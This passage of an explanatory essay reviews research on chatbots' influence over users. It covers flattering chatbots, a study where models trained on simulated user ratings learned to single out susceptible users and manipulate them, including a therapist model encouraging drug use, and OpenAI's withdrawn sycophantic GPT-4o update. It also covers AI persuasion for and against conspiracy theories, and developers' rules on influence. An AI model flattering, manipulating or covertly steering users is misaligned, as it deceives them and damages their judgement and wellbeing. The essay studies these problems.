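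The effects of repeated use are more worrying. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, mostly unwise things they were considering doing. People consistently found the flattering version more helpful and understanding than the others, and felt increasingly understood by it over time. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family.

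They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than people who had used the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. The difference is small, but a developer who surveyed them just about the chatbot would have seen only approval. Their approval had not worn off by the end of the three weeks.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They usually said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the other participants to cite the most useful advice as a reason. This makes their preference a poor measure of how useful the advice was, though people may reasonably want to feel understood.

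Cheng and colleagues came close to testing whether people still approve of a chatbot's flattering answers once they know how it produced them. At the end of the live experiment, they told participants that the chatbot had been following an instruction to agree or disagree with them, but they had already collected the ratings and did not ask for them again. In the preprint, they suggest that people might stop approving of the answers, just as they lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

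Most of these measures concern opinions and intentions, but chatbots' advice also seems to affect what people do. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice about health, careers and relationships. Sharma and colleagues add that the experiment found no clear long-term benefit to well-being. In another experiment that *Tailored to you* cites, however, few participants adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

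### What happens when developers train on approval

Researchers had already shown in simulations that training on approval could produce manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers, and the models learned to give those answers. In one setting, a model acting as a therapist encouraged users with a history of addiction to take drugs. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. An average rating or a spot check of ordinary conversations would probably not have exposed the problem.

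A milder version of this happened in a real product a few months later. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

Sharma and colleagues tested a more typical arrangement than training directly on raw ratings. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement and generated 32 answers to each. They then used a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best answer from larger and larger sets. As the sets grew, the share of picks that took over the user's judgement hardly rose or fell. Training with this reward model would therefore probably not have made the problem much worse, but it would not have solved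 it either.

This fits Anthropic's report that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next but hasn't disappeared. But in the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine whether the share rose because the models had changed, because users had begun to confide in them more, or because different users were giving ratings.

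### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

A chatbot can also change people's minds in a way that most observers welcome. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later.

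If we accept this result but object when Claude confirms someone's delusion, we should be able to name a difference other than our agreement with one of the conclusions. Durability doesn't distinguish the two cases, since most of the Claude users who had adopted conspiracy theories also went on believing them. The users' approval doesn't distinguish them either. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, had GPT-4o argue either for or against a theory that participants were unsure about. It raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and participants gave better ratings to the version that argued for the conspiracy.

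Accuracy is a more promising difference. In the 2024 experiment, a professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and found 127 true and one misleading. In a follow-up, Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade people without factual evidence, and the effect disappeared. The most useful evidence comes from the 2026 experiments, in which GPT-4o became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

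Researchers can test whether evidence is persuading people without relying on their own opinion of the conspiracy theory. They can instruct the same system to argue for each side, hold it to the same standard of accuracy, and compare how well it persuades. If it persuades equally well in both directions, people are responding to its skill or its instructions more than to the evidence. If it persuades much better in one direction, the evidence is probably part of the reason. GPT-4o fails this test when it is free to say anything but does much better when it has to be accurate.

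Someone still has to check the facts, and a committed believer may not trust the fact-checker. But people with different values can often agree on whether a document exists or when a building fell.

The test is less helpful for the teacher, because an accurate assistant could probably make either life more attractive to her. If it could do both equally well, we would know that it could steer her, but not which life she should choose. The assistant should at least give her a memoir by a happy consultant and one by a happy teacher.

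### How often people change their answers anyway

A developer needs to know how often people change their minds without a chatbot before it credits or blames one for changing someone's mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* provides some evidence. Keswani and colleagues repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how many years a transplant would add to their lives. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled.

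The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. They departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. Someone who saw a case ten times and chose the same patient nine times would have a rate of 10%. Answers varied more when the considerations conflicted than when nearly all of them favoured the same patient.

It's hard to say how much of this was reconsideration. The researchers grouped people by how steady their answers were and how steadily they weighed the patients' characteristics from session to session.

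| Group | People | What changed | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 196 | They relied on fewer characteristics over time | They had worked out what mattered to them, or they were tired |
| Less steady answers, steady weighing | 55 | Very little, and they kept using many characteristics | The cases were close, or their views were not yet settled |
| Less steady answers and weighing | 153 | They shifted weight between characteristics | Random variation, or they treated each case separately |

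The researchers split participants at the median on each measure, so about half would have counted as less steady however steady everyone was. The 153 people in the last group therefore didn't necessarily answer erratically. They took less time over their answers than the 55 in the middle group, which suggests noise in their answers. Across all participants, however, those who took longer were slightly less consistent, so some of the variation probably came from difficulty deciding.

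The study therefore can't separate the 6–20% into reflection and noise. The repetitions within each session could help distinguish them. Someone who gives different answers to the same case within 20 minutes has probably not adopted a new moral outlook. If she gives one answer every time in the first week and the other every time in the second, reconsideration is more likely. The overall stability score combines both kinds of change.

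Asking people for their reasons would help more. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even when collected over several sessions, don't reveal why a person's preferences changed. A participant might explain that she had stopped counting a patient's past drinking against them because she now saw it as part of an illness. Her explanation can be mistaken or invented afterwards, but researchers can at least discuss it with her.

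Studies of chatbots should include a comparison group that receives no advice. Suppose 20% of users reverse their preference between two jobs after a persuasive conversation, but 15% of similar people do so when they are simply asked twice. The conversation then accounts for a net change of only about five percentage points.

### What developers' rules say about endorsement

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for their models that restrict influence on users. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. Its example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. The test is easy to apply here because that person would probably give the same answer before and after relying on Claude. The constitution doesn't specify when the person should reflect if the two answers differ. A man who lets Claude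 write every message to his friends might have hated the idea at first but be content with it after two years, perhaps because he no longer trusts himself to write one.

Another rule in the constitution avoids this difficulty. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. An assessor can apply this rule when the advice is given, whatever the user says later. It would rule out searching for the memoir most likely to sway the teacher, unless the assistant was willing to tell her how it had chosen the book. But the rule relies on a model's judgement of its own conduct, and a model that judged the search acceptable might be willing to disclose it.

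The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec emphasizes what the assistant does more than what the user would endorse. It forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis, and tells it not to flatter them. It also asks the assistant to support users' relationships with other people. An assessor can check most of this in a transcript without deciding whether to rely on the user's earlier or later judgment. However, the rules give less guidance when a user asks for help in changing herself. Like the constitution, the Model Spec doesn't set a time at which her approval should count.

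In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) come closer to saying which self's approval counts. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the paper is a research proposal, not company policy. They want AI systems to help people flourish, and they distinguish guidance that a user has authorised from goals that someone else sets for her. The user authorises guidance before receiving it, so her earlier self's approval comes first. Authorisation works well for a specific goal, such as drinking less. But if the teacher asks an assistant to support her "long-term development", she has authorised almost anything, and the assistant could cite her request whether it steered her towards the firm or the school.

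### A study that could compare the two verdicts

To learn how approval before a decision relates to approval afterwards, researchers would have to survey the same people both times. They could recruit people who are undecided between two reasonable options and have asked for advice. An assistant would recommend one option to some of them and the other to others, at random. A third group would get balanced information without a recommendation, and a fourth would only answer the survey questions.

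Before receiving any advice, all participants would score both options and say what would count as the decision going well and which kinds of influence they would accept. They would answer some questions twice, to measure noise. They would score the options again immediately after the conversation, and once more after the researchers explained exactly how the assistant chose its advice. A year later, the researchers would record what each person had done, ask for the scores and reasons again, and check things that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the advice, such as income, health and whether the person still sees friends.

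They could then distinguish several outcomes that a thumbs up cannot:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Both recommendations lead to equally high approval after a year | Approval does not show which advice was better |
| One recommendation leads to much more approval | People's later selves favour that option, though not necessarily their earlier ones |
| Approval falls once people learn how the assistant chose its advice | They had approved partly because they didn't know |
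| Opinions change just as much in the group that only answered questions | The advice did not cause the change |

The study would have to be large, because many people would ignore the recommendation and the researchers would need to keep them in the comparison so that the groups remained alike. If the advice changed what 20% of participants did, and those people became 20 percentage points more likely to approve, the whole group's approval would rise by only four points. Reliably detecting a rise from 80% to 84% would take about 1,500 people in each group. The researchers would also have to follow up with participants who stopped answering, since people who regret a decision may be less willing to talk about it.

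Steering people at random into parenthood or a new career would be wrong, but researchers could start with choices that are easier to reverse, such as taking an evening class or spending three months on a different team at work. These change people less, so the results might not carry over to the teacher's decision. For larger choices, researchers could give everyone balanced information and two accounts before they decide, one by someone who accepted and one by someone who declined, and vary only which account people read first.
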